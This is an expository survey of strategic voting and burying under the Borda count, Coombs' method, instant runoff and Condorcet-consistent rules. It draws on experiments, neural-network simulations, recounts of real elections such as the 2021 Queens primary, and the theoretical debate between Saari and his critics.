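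In *Social Rankings in Human-Computer Committees*, Bitan, Gal and colleagues recruited 335 people online for a related task. Committees of three ranked four budget categories, and the rule chose the ranking that reversed as few majority preferences as possible. This rule always puts a Condorcet winner first. Each member scored a point for every pair of categories that the chosen ranking put in their preferred order. Over five rounds people voted less truthfully, but their scores did not improve significantly. In the weakest of the three positions, people playing with two other people averaged 1.28 points, while a computer program that always voted truthfully averaged 2.82. False ballots can therefore lower a voter's score even when everyone's preferences are public. But members were trying to improve a whole ranking, which is harder than putting one rival last.

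Complexity also seems to discourage strategic voting under instant runoff. *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* concludes from experiments with candidates on a left-right line that people vote strategically only when the calculation is not too demanding. According to Baujard and colleagues, people in these experiments voted sincerely under instant runoff, and the central candidate, who was the Condorcet winner, lost all 16 elections. This protection against strategy does not carry over to Coombs' method, because burying is simple under that rule.

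The Borda count can still elect the Condorcet winner when voters know little about each other's preferences. In *The Problem of the Divided Majority* (Granic, 2016), groups of seven chose among four candidates eight times. Two voters ranked A > D > C > B, three ranked B > D > C > A and two ranked C > D > A > B, with payoffs of 100, 80, 60 and 40 units from first choice to last. D was everyone's second choice and the Condorcet winner. Some groups knew these preferences, while others saw only the results of their earlier elections. The Borda count and approval voting elected D at high rates in both cases. Plurality almost never elected D when voters did not know the preferences.

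This result provides little evidence about burying, however. On sincere Borda ballots, with 3 points for a first place and 0 for a last, D has 14 points, C 11, B 9 and A 8. Neither A's nor B's supporters can elect their favorite with any false ballots, and C's supporters can at best tie C with D at 11. *Voting for Compromises* covers newer experiments with up to 1,200 voters in an electorate, but these also concern whether the Borda count finds compromise candidates.

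### Neural networks trained to vote strategically

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, which are programs that adjust their internal numbers to fit examples. Each network was trained to cast one voter's ballot, while all the other voters voted sincerely. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

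They used eight rules: plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count, Black's rule, minimax, Nanson's rule, Split Cycle and Stable Voting. The last five are Condorcet-consistent. Split Cycle discards the narrowest win in every majority cycle and elects any candidate left undefeated. Stable Voting chooses among the Split Cycle winners when there are several.

Each network received the voter's own utilities, which are numbers for how much the voter values each candidate, and one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

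- how many first places each candidate has
- the order of the candidates by first places
- who would win if everyone voted sincerely
- who beats whom head to head
- who beats whom, with the wins ordered from narrowest to widest
- the exact margin of every head-to-head result

Holliday and colleagues measured the gain from a ballot as the voter's utility for the resulting winner minus their utility for the sincere winner, divided by the utility gap between their best and worst candidates. Suppose a voter values A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0, and a sincere ballot would elect B. A ballot that elects A scores 0.4, and one that elects C scores −0.6. The average over thousands of elections therefore counts failures as well as successes, unlike the simulations in the previous section.

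The Borda count was highly manipulable by this measure. A network could profit from knowing only who beats whom, and a smaller one could learn to do so than under Stable Voting. Knowing the exact margins, or just their order, raised the gains further under the Borda count and Black's rule but made little difference under the other rules. Black's rule seems to inherit this weakness from the Borda count. Knowing only first choices was much less useful. With six candidates, it allowed clear gains only under plurality and at best tiny ones under the Borda count. To gain much under the Borda count, a voter therefore needs a more detailed poll than the usual one, which asks only for a favorite.

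Instant runoff gave a voter with full information more to gain from strategic voting than some of the other rules did, but networks with partial information captured little of that gain. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable rules overall. When Holliday and colleagues placed voters and candidates at random in a two-dimensional political space, even the best networks could not gain by voting strategically under minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule. Under two other models of the electorate, they could gain under every rule, including Nanson's, even though it is NP-hard to manipulate. A network that knew only who would win if everyone voted sincerely got 30 to 40 percent of the best possible gain under instant runoff, but almost nothing or a loss under minimax and Split Cycle.

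These results agree with the full-information simulations about the Borda count but not about instant runoff, which was clearly more resistant than minimax in those simulations. The simulations tested whether any group could change the result, whereas each network controlled only one ballot in a committee. A single voter can change the result only when it is nearly tied, and Holliday and colleagues found that how ties were handled made a significant difference under instant runoff. The network study is therefore better evidence about small committees than about parties.

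It is also better evidence of how useful the information is than of how people would use it. A typical network trained on about 600 batches of 512 elections, drawn from the same model as the elections it was tested on. No human voter gets that much practice, though Holliday and colleagues point out that people could use such a network to help them vote.

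## Evidence from real ballots and from elections decided by points

Experiments assign preferences to a few people on a committee. Public elections with ranked ballots supply the real preferences of thousands of voters, and anyone with the ballots can recount them under another rule. But nearly all these voters were voting under instant runoff. We can use a recount to find insincere ballots that would have worked under the other rule, but not to learn how many people would have cast them.

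### American ballots recounted under the Borda count

Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 American ranked-ballot elections held between 2004 and 2023, from school board contests to presidential primaries, using five versions of the Borda count. Three differ only in how they score incomplete ballots. The other two share leftover points among the unranked candidates and widen the gaps between scores near the top of the ballot. With six candidates, one uses a quadratic scale of 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the other uses an exponential scale of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

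| Share of elections in which... | Nothing for the unranked | Points shared | Modified count | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation could elect someone else | 46.6% | 22.3% | 0% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Compromising could elect someone else | 10% | 13.8% | 20.4% | 16.6% | 17.6% |
| The Condorcet winner loses | 4.8% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Removing some losers changes the winner | 3.3% | 4.3% | 9.6% | 5.1% | 4.8% |

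Their program tested truncation by taking every ballot that ranked a losing candidate above the winner and cutting it off just before the winner. It tested compromising by moving the losing candidate to the top of those ballots. Instant runoff was vulnerable to compromising in only 3.8 percent of the elections.

The modified Borda count, which Emerson favors, performs on truncation as he promises but has the worst figure in each of the other rows. Fox and Bruyns suggest that its short ballots give candidates so few points that the margins between them are small and easy to overturn.

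The oddest result comes from a 2018 council election in San Leandro, California, with only two candidates. Aguilar had 11,902 first places and Thomas had 11,358. If a first place had earned 2 points, a second place 1, and a blank 0, Thomas would have won by 30,286 points to 30,226. A voter who ranks both candidates gives the favorite a one-point lead, while a voter who names only one gives that candidate a two-point lead. Thomas had 604 more of these single-name ballots, called bullet votes, and the extra points from them outweighed Aguilar's lead of 544 first places.

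This did not require strategic voting in San Leandro. A second choice has no effect in a two-candidate race under instant runoff, so voters could reasonably leave it blank. The same problem affects the whole dataset, because voters might have ranked fewer candidates if they knew that blanks earned no points, or more under the modified count, although Minneapolis voters could rank no more than three.

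### Burying in a real election

Fox and Bruyns did not test burying, but their truncation figures give a rough minimum for its effect, at least when unranked candidates share the leftover points. Under that rule, two identical short ballots have the same effect as two complete ballots that rank the missing candidates in opposite orders. A group willing to submit false rankings can therefore do nearly everything that truncation can, and usually more.

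The ballots that they report for the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president, in New York City, allow a direct test.

| First choice | No second choice | Crowley second | Richards second | Van Bramer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley | 35,009 | – | 29,717 | 15,573 |
| Richards | 33,452 | 33,546 | – | 13,493 |
| Van Bramer | 11,721 | 10,854 | 11,731 | – |

Richards beats Crowley head to head by 92,222 to 91,153 and is the Condorcet winner. All five Borda versions elect Crowley. When unranked candidates share the leftover points, Crowley leads by 422,680.5 to 420,891, mainly because more Richards voters put Crowley second than Crowley voters put Richards second.

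The next table gives the size of the smallest group of voters that could have replaced the sincere winner with the other leading candidate. For Coombs' method, a ballot that names only one candidate gives no one a last-place vote. For minimax, the size of a defeat is the difference in votes.

| Rule | Sincere winner | False ballots needed | Share of the rival's first-choice voters |
|---|---|---|---|
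| Borda count, points shared | Crowley | 1,790 | 2% |
| Coombs | Richards | 18,419 | 23% |
| Minimax | Richards | 31,682 | 39% |
| Instant runoff | Richards | None work | – |

This race was extremely close, and the Borda count is most fragile in close races, so the gap between the rules would often be smaller in other elections. Still, the result fits the general pattern in the invented elections of the earlier sections.

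The false ballots under the Borda count would also have elected the candidate whom most voters preferred. Similarly, in the 2022 election for Alaska's House District 6, Vance had about 52 percent of the first places but would have lost the Borda count by 92.5 points if unranked candidates shared the leftover points. Ninety-three of Vance's supporters could have reversed that result by burying the Borda winner, Flora. Some of the opportunities for strategy in these recounts would therefore have let a majority get its way. This is a poor defense of the Borda count, because the majority would have needed false ballots.

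Mutual burying would have been much more harmful in Queens. If every voter who ranked Crowley and Richards first and second, in either order, had moved their second choice to last place, Richards would have finished with 391,174 points and Van Bramer with 390,267.5. If 907 of the voters who named only Crowley had then added Van Bramer as their second choice, Van Bramer would have won with 18 percent of the first-place votes.

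### The psychologists' elections

The best real data on Coombs' method come from the American Psychological Association, whose members rank five candidates for president. In *Social choice observed*, Chamberlin, Cohen and Coombs (1984) examined five of these elections. Many ballots were incomplete, so the researchers filled in the missing preferences in two ways, which gave ten reconstructed elections.

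Grofman and Feld report that all ten elections had a Condorcet winner and that Coombs' method elected that candidate every time. Instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner twice, and plurality failed five times. They conjecture that the voters' preferences were single-peaked on balance, but they could not reanalyze the ballots to check.

Coombs' method did less well at resisting strategic voting. The smallest group that could manipulate it averaged 421.6 voters, almost the same as the 424.1 for plurality. Instant runoff could be manipulated in only one of the ten reconstructions, though in that one 35 voters were enough.

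The size of the group needed to manipulate an election varied more under Coombs' method than under plurality, with standard deviations of 476.4 and 256.4 voters. The standard deviation for Coombs' method is larger than its average of 422, and group sizes cannot be negative, so some elections that needed very large groups must have pulled the average up. Coombs' method was therefore probably easier to manipulate in a typical one of these elections than the average suggests. The sample is also small, with ten reconstructions of five elections, and the two versions of each election share most of their ballots.

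*The robust beauty of APA presidential elections*, a later study of the same organization, compared seven rules, including the Borda count, Coombs' method and instant runoff, on thirteen elections. It found that they frequently agreed on the winner and even on the order of the other candidates. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods*, which covers four of the Association's elections, describes the preferences on the ballots as "likely sincere". That seems plausible, since these people were voting under instant runoff, where burying gains nothing.

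If the rules usually agree on sincere ballots, how they handle insincere ones matters relatively more. The rules don't always agree, however. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 real elections, half of them political contests in the United States, Australia and Scotland. The researchers also generated millions of artificial elections from survey data. They tested several versions of the Borda count and concluded that instant runoff and Condorcet-consistent rules performed best.

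### Nominating presidents in Kiribati

Few public elections have used points, and the best-documented case of tactical voting in one comes from Kiribati, a Pacific island republic. Its parliament chooses three or four of its members to stand for president, and the public then elects one of them by plurality. When there were too many nominees, each member of parliament used to rank four, who received 4, 3, 2 and 1 points.

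In 1991 the popular first president could not stand again, and four political groups put forward two candidates each. Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, reproduces the count from an earlier study by Howard Van Trease:

| Candidate | Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
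| Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

The first four went forward to the public vote. Van Trease found that the government and the Waaki ae Boou group had agreed to swap preferences to keep out Tito and Tentoa, two of the country's more popular politicians. Boanareke and Tinga, whom nobody had ranked first, took the remaining places. They went back to their home islands without campaigning and together won less than 10 percent of the public vote. Teannaki became president.

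Reilly calls this a clear case of strategic manipulation of the Borda count. The alliance's voting was certainly strategic, but it is weaker evidence that members misstated their preferences. The totals suggest that most members of the alliance ranked their own leader first, the two dummy candidates next and their partners' leader fourth. A government member may honestly have preferred Boanareke, a former minister, to the leader of the opposition. Ranking Boanareke above Teiwaki, the ally who meant to campaign, looks more calculated, but we have no independent record of what these members thought.

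The alliance may not have needed false rankings anyway. Each of the 41 members gave out 10 points. A bloc of b members that divides its points evenly among four candidates gives each of them 2.5b, while an outsider can get at most 4(41 − b) from everybody else. The bloc takes all four places if

2.5b > 4(41 − b),

which requires 26 members. In 1991, 28 members ranked one of the alliance's two leaders first. With four places to fill, a well-organized bloc of about 62 percent could shut everyone else out simply by voting for its own people in a planned rotation.

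Kiribati gave up the Borda count in 2002 but still had dummy candidates in 2024, which supports this reading. Fox and Bruyns still list the country as a user of the count, but the encyclopedia article *2024 Kiribati presidential election* describes a newer procedure in which parliament removes surplus nominees by secret ballot in two rounds. In September 2024 the ruling party, with 33 of the 45 members, used its majority to take all four nominations. Island Times' *Taneti Maamau in pole position to be president again* (2024) reported that people were calling three of the four dummy candidates. RNZ (2024) reported that three candidates remained by polling day, all from the ruling party.

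### Nauru and Slovenia

Nauru, a single island with about 10,000 people, has elected its parliament on a points scale since 1971. A first place is worth 1 point, a second ½, a third ⅓ and so on. Reilly traces the rule to Desmond Dowdall, then the country's secretary for justice, who wanted something simpler than transferring votes between candidates. International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature* calls this kind of scale a modified Borda count, but it is unrelated to Emerson's rule of the same name. Voters must rank every candidate, so they cannot truncate.

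Dowdall's scale, which Nauru uses, lies between plurality and the Borda count. In the 45-40-15 election, plurality elects A, the Borda count elects B, and Dowdall's scale leaves them tied at 70 points.

Nauru's scale also limits the damage from burying. A voter who moves a rival from second place to last among m candidates takes away ½ − 1/m points, which is less than half the value of a first place. Under the Borda count, the loss approaches the full value of a first place as candidates are added. In the five-candidate election, with one seat to fill, B leads A by 74.5 to 73.5 on Nauru's scale. Four A supporters must bury B for A to win, compared with two under the Borda count. With twelve candidates, it takes three voters on Nauru's scale and one under the Borda count. But voters have more reason to compromise on Nauru's scale, because moving a candidate from second to first doubles the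 points that candidate gets from the ballot.

Reilly found no evidence of damaging strategic voting in Nauru, but he adds that there is "precious little evidence for its absence". He thinks strategic voting is unlikely in mass elections because voters would need a lot of information and coordination. Parties can supply both, but Nauru has no formal parties. Most of its districts also have a few hundred voters and elect two members, and family and tribal ties strongly influence how people vote. Nauru's experience may therefore not carry over to larger countries.

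Slovenia uses the Borda count for two seats in its parliament, one for the Italian minority and one for the Hungarian. Each community has two or three rival groups, and supporters of the rule hoped it would favor a candidate acceptable to all of them over the leader of the largest group. But Slovenian election law also limits each voter to one candidate, and it is unclear whether this limit applies to these seats. If most voters name only one candidate, the count becomes close to plurality. There seems to be no published estimate of how often voters in either country bury a rival.

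### An award that two omissions decided

Sports journalists use points more often than governments do. For baseball's Most Valuable Player awards, each writer ranks ten players, who get 14, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 point. In 1999 Iván Rodríguez, a catcher, won the American League award with 252 points. Pedro Martínez, a pitcher, got 239 points despite having more first-place votes, eight to seven. Two of the 28 writers left Martínez off their ballots. If both had ranked him just fourth, he would have gained 14 points and won by 253 to 252.

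The omissions therefore decided the award, on any reasonable guess about where the two writers would otherwise have ranked him. Both argued that pitchers should not win this award because they play in only a fraction of the games and have an award of their own. If they believed this, their ballots were sincere, but critics pointed out that one of them had included two pitchers the year before. Under the points system, each writer could deny one leading player a large number of points, whether out of principle, a grudge or a wish to help somebody else.

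Researchers cannot tell from a ballot alone whether a strange ranking is tactical or sincere. They also need interviews, leaked instructions or some other record of the voter's preferences.

### Coombs' method and Condorcet-consistent rules in use

No public election appears to have used Coombs' method, so it has no comparable record to examine. In 2004, Grofman and Feld described it as virtually unknown outside the academic literature on voting and not especially well known within it.

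Condorcet-consistent rules have had slightly more use. Marquette, Michigan, used Nanson's rule in the 1920s, although Grofman and Feld believed that nobody had adopted it. Fox and Bruyns know of no political election under Copeland's rule, ranked pairs or Schulze's rule, but some private organizations have used Schulze's rule. The Debian software project has elected its leader by it since 2003, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used it for several board elections. These electorates are informed and have no party machines, so even if strategic voting caused no trouble there, that would be little evidence about a contested race for mayor.

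The largest collection of polls comes from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a poll. *BallotRank* (2026) analyzed 22,309 of these polls and found a Condorcet winner in 73.62 percent. By contrast, all but two of 538 American ranked-ballot elections had a Condorcet winner.

The American figure is good evidence about sincere preferences, since these were also instant-runoff ballots. One of the exceptions in Fox and Bruyns's data, a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, produced a majority cycle. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 256 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 599 and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 48.

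The website's polls are harder to interpret. Its users do have a reason to bury, so false cycles could explain why some polls have no Condorcet winner. Small polls also produce exact ties, and the preferences of groups choosing a film or a restaurant may form real cycles more often than those of voters choosing a mayor. The share of polls without a Condorcet winner doesn't show how much each cause contributes, and nobody seems to have asked the voters whether they buried.

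## The case for electing the Condorcet winner

Some reasons to elect the Condorcet winner would hold even if nobody voted strategically. The simplest is that if any other candidate wins, more than half of the voters would have preferred the Condorcet winner.

### Majorities that the Borda count overrules

The first section summarized Condorcet's example with 81 voters. These are the full rankings:

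| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A > B > C |
| 1 | A > C > B |
| 29 | B > A > C |
| 10 | B > C > A |
| 10 | C > A > B |
| 1 | C > B > A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, but B wins the Borda count with 109 points to A's 101 and C's 33. Changing the points for each place would not make A the outright winner unless a second place earned more than a first. If a first place earns x points, a second place y and a last place z, A gets 31x + 39y + 11z and B gets 39x + 31y + 11z, so B leads by 8(x − y).

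Fishburn (1974) showed in *Paradoxes of voting* that, for any number m ≥ 3 of candidates, there is an election in which at least m − 2 of them outscore the Condorcet winner under every positional rule (as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). With ten candidates, the Condorcet winner can finish ninth.

Coombs' method elects A in Condorcet's example, because C is eliminated with 59 last places and A then beats B. But A wins by only one vote, and the mathematician Donald Saari argues that B is the better choice for these voters. The Borda count is harder to defend when it rejects a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first. In an example from XYZ Homework's textbook *Math in Society*, Seattle loses a Borda count despite having 51 percent of the first choices. The book adds that people sometimes defend the count as a way to reach consensus, because it can choose a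 more broadly acceptable option than the majority's favorite.

That defense draws on the objection that majority rule ignores how strongly people feel. In the earlier election, where 55 voters rank A > B > C and 45 rank B > C > A, the Borda count elects B, while every Condorcet-consistent rule elects A. If the 55 only slightly prefer A to B and the 45 find A intolerable, electing B seems more humane.

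The trouble is that a ranking contains no information about strength of feeling. The Borda count uses the number of places between two candidates as a substitute, and that number depends on who else is running. An example from Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, illustrates this:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 29 | A > B > C > D |
| 28 | B > A > C > D |
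| 22 | C > D > A > B |
| 21 | C > D > B > A |

Here 57 voters prefer both A and B to the other two candidates, yet C wins the Borda count with 186 points to A's 165 and B's 163. Kondratev and Nesterov would count this in the rule's favor if the aim is to protect minorities. They measure how large a group with the same favorites must be before one of those favorites is sure to win, and how large a group must be to keep out the candidates it likes least. The Borda count gives majorities relatively little power to elect one of their favorites, but it gives groups a lot of power to keep out the candidates they like least.

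But if D withdraws, A wins with 108 points to B's 106 and C's 86, even though no voter has changed their ranking of A, B and C. All 100 voters ranked D directly below C, but having D as a second candidate had given the minority the result it wanted.

Black's rule elects A with or without D, since A beats every rival. Kondratev and Nesterov nevertheless include Black's rule among the rules that best protect minorities, because it uses Borda points when there is no Condorcet winner. A rule that really took account of how strongly voters feel would have to ask them for grades, which they could exaggerate. In the German surveys, which asked for ratings, the Borda count chose the highest-rated politician only slightly more often than the Condorcet-consistent rules did, so using a Condorcet-consistent rule gives up little on this measure.

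The majority argument only partly supports Coombs' method. The method is guaranteed to elect a majority's first choice only if eliminations stop once a candidate has a majority of first-place votes. Even with that rule, it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner who isn't the first choice of a majority.

### Losing candidates and similar candidates

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with them. C and D are clones in the last example. Clones hurt each other under plurality. Tideman recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl called Michelle and nominating her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

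Under the Borda count, a clone can help instead. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. B's party then adds B', whom everyone ranks just below B. The ballots become 60 for A > B > B' and 40 for B > B' > A, and B wins by 140 points to 120.

Quiggin (2004), in *The Borda voting system is fatally defective*, uses this example to argue that the count is unworkable if anyone may stand. A's supporters can fight back by splitting their second places evenly between B and B', which gives A 120 points and B 110. This fails in a closer race. If A has 54 supporters and B has 46, B wins by 119 to 108. (B's party has to hide which of its two candidates it will support, or all of A's supporters would put that one last.)

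A's party can also nominate a second candidate of its own, but B's party can then add a third. Suppose everyone ranks each party's candidates in the same order. Each A supporter then places A above B by as many places as A's party has candidates, and each B supporter places B above A by as many places as B's party has candidates. So the party whose number of voters multiplied by its number of candidates is larger wins. In the 60–40 election, one A candidate loses to two B candidates because 60 × 1 is less than 40 × 2. Two A candidates beat two B candidates, tie with three and lose to four. Quiggin concludes that the only solution is to restrict who may stand, and that any procedure for doing this becomes in effect a first round of voting.

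"Unworkable" may be too strong, because many elections require deposits or signatures, parties can limit themselves to one nominee, and real voters will not all rank two allies next to each other. But these limits only stop deliberate duplication. Candidates who stand for their own reasons can also change the result, even if they have no chance of winning.

*Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) gives an example with 100 voters and six candidates. A, B and C each beat all of D, E and F head to head. With all six on the ballot, C has 289 Borda points, A 285 and B 283. If the three weak candidates drop out, B has 117, A 105 and C 78, so the order of the top three is reversed. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 51 to 49 and C by 54 to 46, but wins neither Borda count.

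A Condorcet-consistent rule would elect A both times, because A's head-to-head wins do not depend on which losers are on the ballot.

This protection lasts only while there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rule elects A. If B withdraws, C beats A. Similarly, if the rule elects B, A wins when C withdraws, and if it elects C, B wins when A withdraws. So under every rule that follows the majority when two candidates are left, including the Borda count and Coombs' method, some loser can change the result of such an election by withdrawing.

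Protection against clones is a more modest aim, and a rule can achieve it even in a cycle, but minimax does not. Suppose that three allies, A1, A2 and A3, replace A in the 60–40 election, and that all 100 voters rank them next to each other. If 34 voters order them A1 > A2 > A3, 33 A2 > A3 > A1 and 33 A3 > A1 > A2, each ally loses to another by at least 66 to 34. Minimax then elects B, because B loses to each ally by only 60 to 40. Tideman notes that minimax is safe when clones come in pairs, since two candidates cannot form a cycle.

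He designed ranked pairs to solve this problem. It elects A1 here because it keeps the two 67–33 results and discards the 66–34 result that would complete the cycle. His original version could still fail in some elections with ties, so Zavist and Tideman (1989) added a tie-breaking rule to remove these exceptions in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*. Schulze's rule is also independent of clones, and *Split Cycle* (2020) proves the same for the rule it introduces. A city worried about parties nominating many similar candidates would have a reason to choose one of these rules over minimax, although a majority cycle among three close allies is probably rare.

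Instant runoff is also independent of clones, since a clone's votes pass to the other clones when it is eliminated. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2014) proved that it is the only rule with this property among those that repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the lowest positional score. Coombs' method and Baldwin's rule also eliminate candidates this way, so neither is independent of clones.

Under Coombs' method, clones split last-place votes, which makes each of them less likely to be eliminated. In the 60–40 election with B' added, suppose 30 of A's supporters rank B last and the other 30 rank B' last. A then has the most last places, with 40, so without the majority stop A is eliminated despite having 60 first places.

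The stop prevents that result, but it does not help a Condorcet winner who lacks a majority of first places. If 45 voters rank A > B > C, 20 rank B > A > C, 28 rank C > B > A and 7 rank C > A > B, then A beats B by 52 to 48 and C by 65 to 35. Coombs' method eliminates C first, with 65 last places, and elects A. If C's party nominates two more candidates, whom everyone ranks next to C, the 65 last places may divide 22, 22 and 21 among the three. A then has the most last places, with 28, and is eliminated, and B wins with 65 first places. Most of C's supporters prefer B to A, so their party gains from the extra nominations even though every voter has cast a sincere ballot.

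### Stability

A committee that can reopen a decision has another reason to choose the Condorcet winner, since no majority would later vote to replace that winner with a rival. If the committee chooses anyone else, a majority would vote to switch to the Condorcet winner.

Sertel and Sanver (2004), in *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners*, proved a theorem that applies this idea to strategic voters. A strong equilibrium is a set of ballots that no group of voters would want to change, the same kind of stability Green-Armytage looked for. They considered rules that treat voters alike and elect any candidate whom more than half rank first, such as plurality and instant runoff. With an odd number of voters and no voter indifferent between candidates, only the Condorcet winner can win in a strong equilibrium under these rules, and such an equilibrium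 exists whenever there is a Condorcet winner.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner and every voter ranks A first. Those who prefer some rival B are a minority. Whatever they do, more than half of the ballots still rank A first, so A wins.
2. Suppose the winner is not the Condorcet winner. Some majority prefers another candidate, and its members can elect that candidate by all ranking them first.

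Coombs' method meets the theorem's conditions if the count stops as soon as a candidate has a majority of first-place votes. Without that rule it doesn't, but the same proof works if the voters in a majority agree to submit identical rankings, because their first choice then wins.

Only the second step holds for the Borda count. A majority that knows the other ballots can elect anyone, so no candidate except the Condorcet winner can win in a strong equilibrium. But a coalition can sometimes defeat the Condorcet winner too. Sertel and Sanver arrive at the same threshold as Borda's memoir. With three candidates, slightly more than a third of the voters can sometimes defeat a candidate whom everyone else ranks first. That is why the Borda count had no stable set of ballots in the earlier example where 55 of 100 voters ranked A first.

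The theorem implies that strategic voters can elect the Condorcet winner under plurality, so supporters of Condorcet-consistent rules need to explain why we should replace plurality. Sertel and Sanver find it ironic that rules which often fail to elect the Condorcet winner on sincere ballots elect that candidate in equilibrium.

A Condorcet-consistent rule can elect the Condorcet winner from sincere ballots without voters having to coordinate, although burying may still give some voters a reason to vote insincerely. Sertel and Sanver's motivating case is a school election, recalled by the reformer Rowland Hill, in which pupils voted by standing beside the boy they liked best. Some saw that their favorite had more support than he needed and moved to help another candidate, while others gave up on a hopeless one. Voters with secret ballots can't see each other's choices and adjust in this way.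 In Granic's experiment, plurality almost never elected the Condorcet winner when voters did not know each other's preferences.

The stability argument is weaker for public elections, where a dissatisfied majority normally has to wait years for another vote. It also fails in a majority cycle, because whoever wins, some majority wants to replace them. Sertel and Sanver show that a much weaker guarantee always holds. With three candidates, there is at least one whom no rival beats with more than two thirds of the vote. The limit rises to 75 percent with four candidates and 80 percent with five.

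### Winners with few first places

A Condorcet winner can have very little first-choice support. Suppose 48 voters rank A > C > B, 47 rank B > C > A and 5 rank C > A > B. C beats A by 52 to 48 and B by 53 to 47, although 95 of the 100 voters rank someone else first. Many people would doubt that C had a mandate, and C might struggle to govern with so few committed supporters.

Plurality and instant runoff both elect A, who is a worse choice than C by the voters' own rankings, since 47 voters rank A last and 52 prefer C to A. The objection also gives no reason to prefer the Borda count or Coombs' method, because both elect C. Under the Borda count, C gets 105 points, A 101 and B 94. Coombs' method eliminates B, who has 53 last places, and C then beats A.

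The objection is stronger if voters put C second only because they know nothing bad about C. Requiring a complete ranking would then count their ignorance as support. If voters may leave candidates blank, and a named candidate counts as preferred to a blank one, C gets votes only from people who chose to rank C. If all of A's and B's supporters named only their favorite, C would lose to A by 48 to 5 and to B by 47 to 5. A Condorcet winner with few first places therefore needs voters who are willing to rank a second choice. Such a winner can also be easy to defeat by burying. Under minimax, six of A's supporters could make C lose by ranking B second instead of C.

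## The case for the Borda count

The arguments for electing the Condorcet winner assume that head-to-head majorities are the right way to read a set of rankings. Donald Saari, the Borda count's most prominent modern defender, thinks head-to-head counting goes wrong even in Condorcet's own 81-voter example, where A beats both rivals but B has the most Borda points.

### Ballots that cancel out

In a two-candidate race where Sally has 45 supporters and Bill has 40, Saari pairs each Bill supporter with a Sally supporter and sets the pairs aside. Five Sally supporters remain, so Sally wins. With three candidates, he sets aside opposite rankings, such as A > B > C and C > B > A. He also sets aside cyclic groups, such as one ballot each of A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, because every candidate appears once in each place.

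The 81-voter election contains ten of these cyclic groups and one group of the reversed cycle:

| Ranking | All voters | Without the ten cyclic groups | Without the reversed group too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| A > C > B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B > A > C | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| B > C > A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C > A > B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C > B > A | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 48 remaining voters all rank C last and prefer B to A by 28 to 20. A's one-vote win over B in the full election therefore depends on the 33 voters whom Saari sets aside, who prefer A to B by 21 to 12.

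With three candidates, the Borda count is the only positional rule under which opposite rankings and cyclic groups of rankings both cancel, leaving the candidates tied. Every positional rule gives the candidates equal points in a cyclic group, such as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Suppose a first place earns 1 point, a second place s and a last place 0. Under the opposite rankings A > B > C and C > B > A, A and C get 1 point each and B gets 2s. They tie only if s is ½, which is the Borda scale. Head-to-head counting cancels opposite rankings but not cyclic groups.

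A *SIAM News* article from 2000, quoted on the critical web page *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*, reported that everyone Saari had asked thought a cyclic group should produce a tie. That is hard to deny when nobody else votes, but the argument also requires that we can ignore such a group when other people vote too. If C withdraws from the 81-voter election, every reasonable rule, including the Borda count, elects A by 41 to 40, and the 33 voters whom Saari sets aside decide the result.

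Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, objects that Saari's step already assumes that an election should measure what the Borda count measures. Removing a cyclic group changes nothing if the aim is to measure how highly voters place each candidate, but it changes a lot if the aim is to measure support for each preference between two candidates, because it removes two votes for A over B and only one for B over A. Risse thinks that there is no neutral way to choose between these aims, and that both approaches are reasonable and neither side can refute the other.

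The disagreement is about how much a two-place gap should count. In the cyclic group, two voters rank A one place above B, and one voter ranks B two places above A. These preferences cancel only if a two-place gap counts twice as much as a one-place gap.

Saari also argues that head-to-head counting discards the information that voters are rational. The cyclic group produces three results of 2 to 1, but so would two voters who rank the candidates A > B > C and C > B > A and a third, irrational voter who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Risse replies that officials have the rankings and can see that nobody is irrational, and that the Borda count does not apply to voters without rankings.

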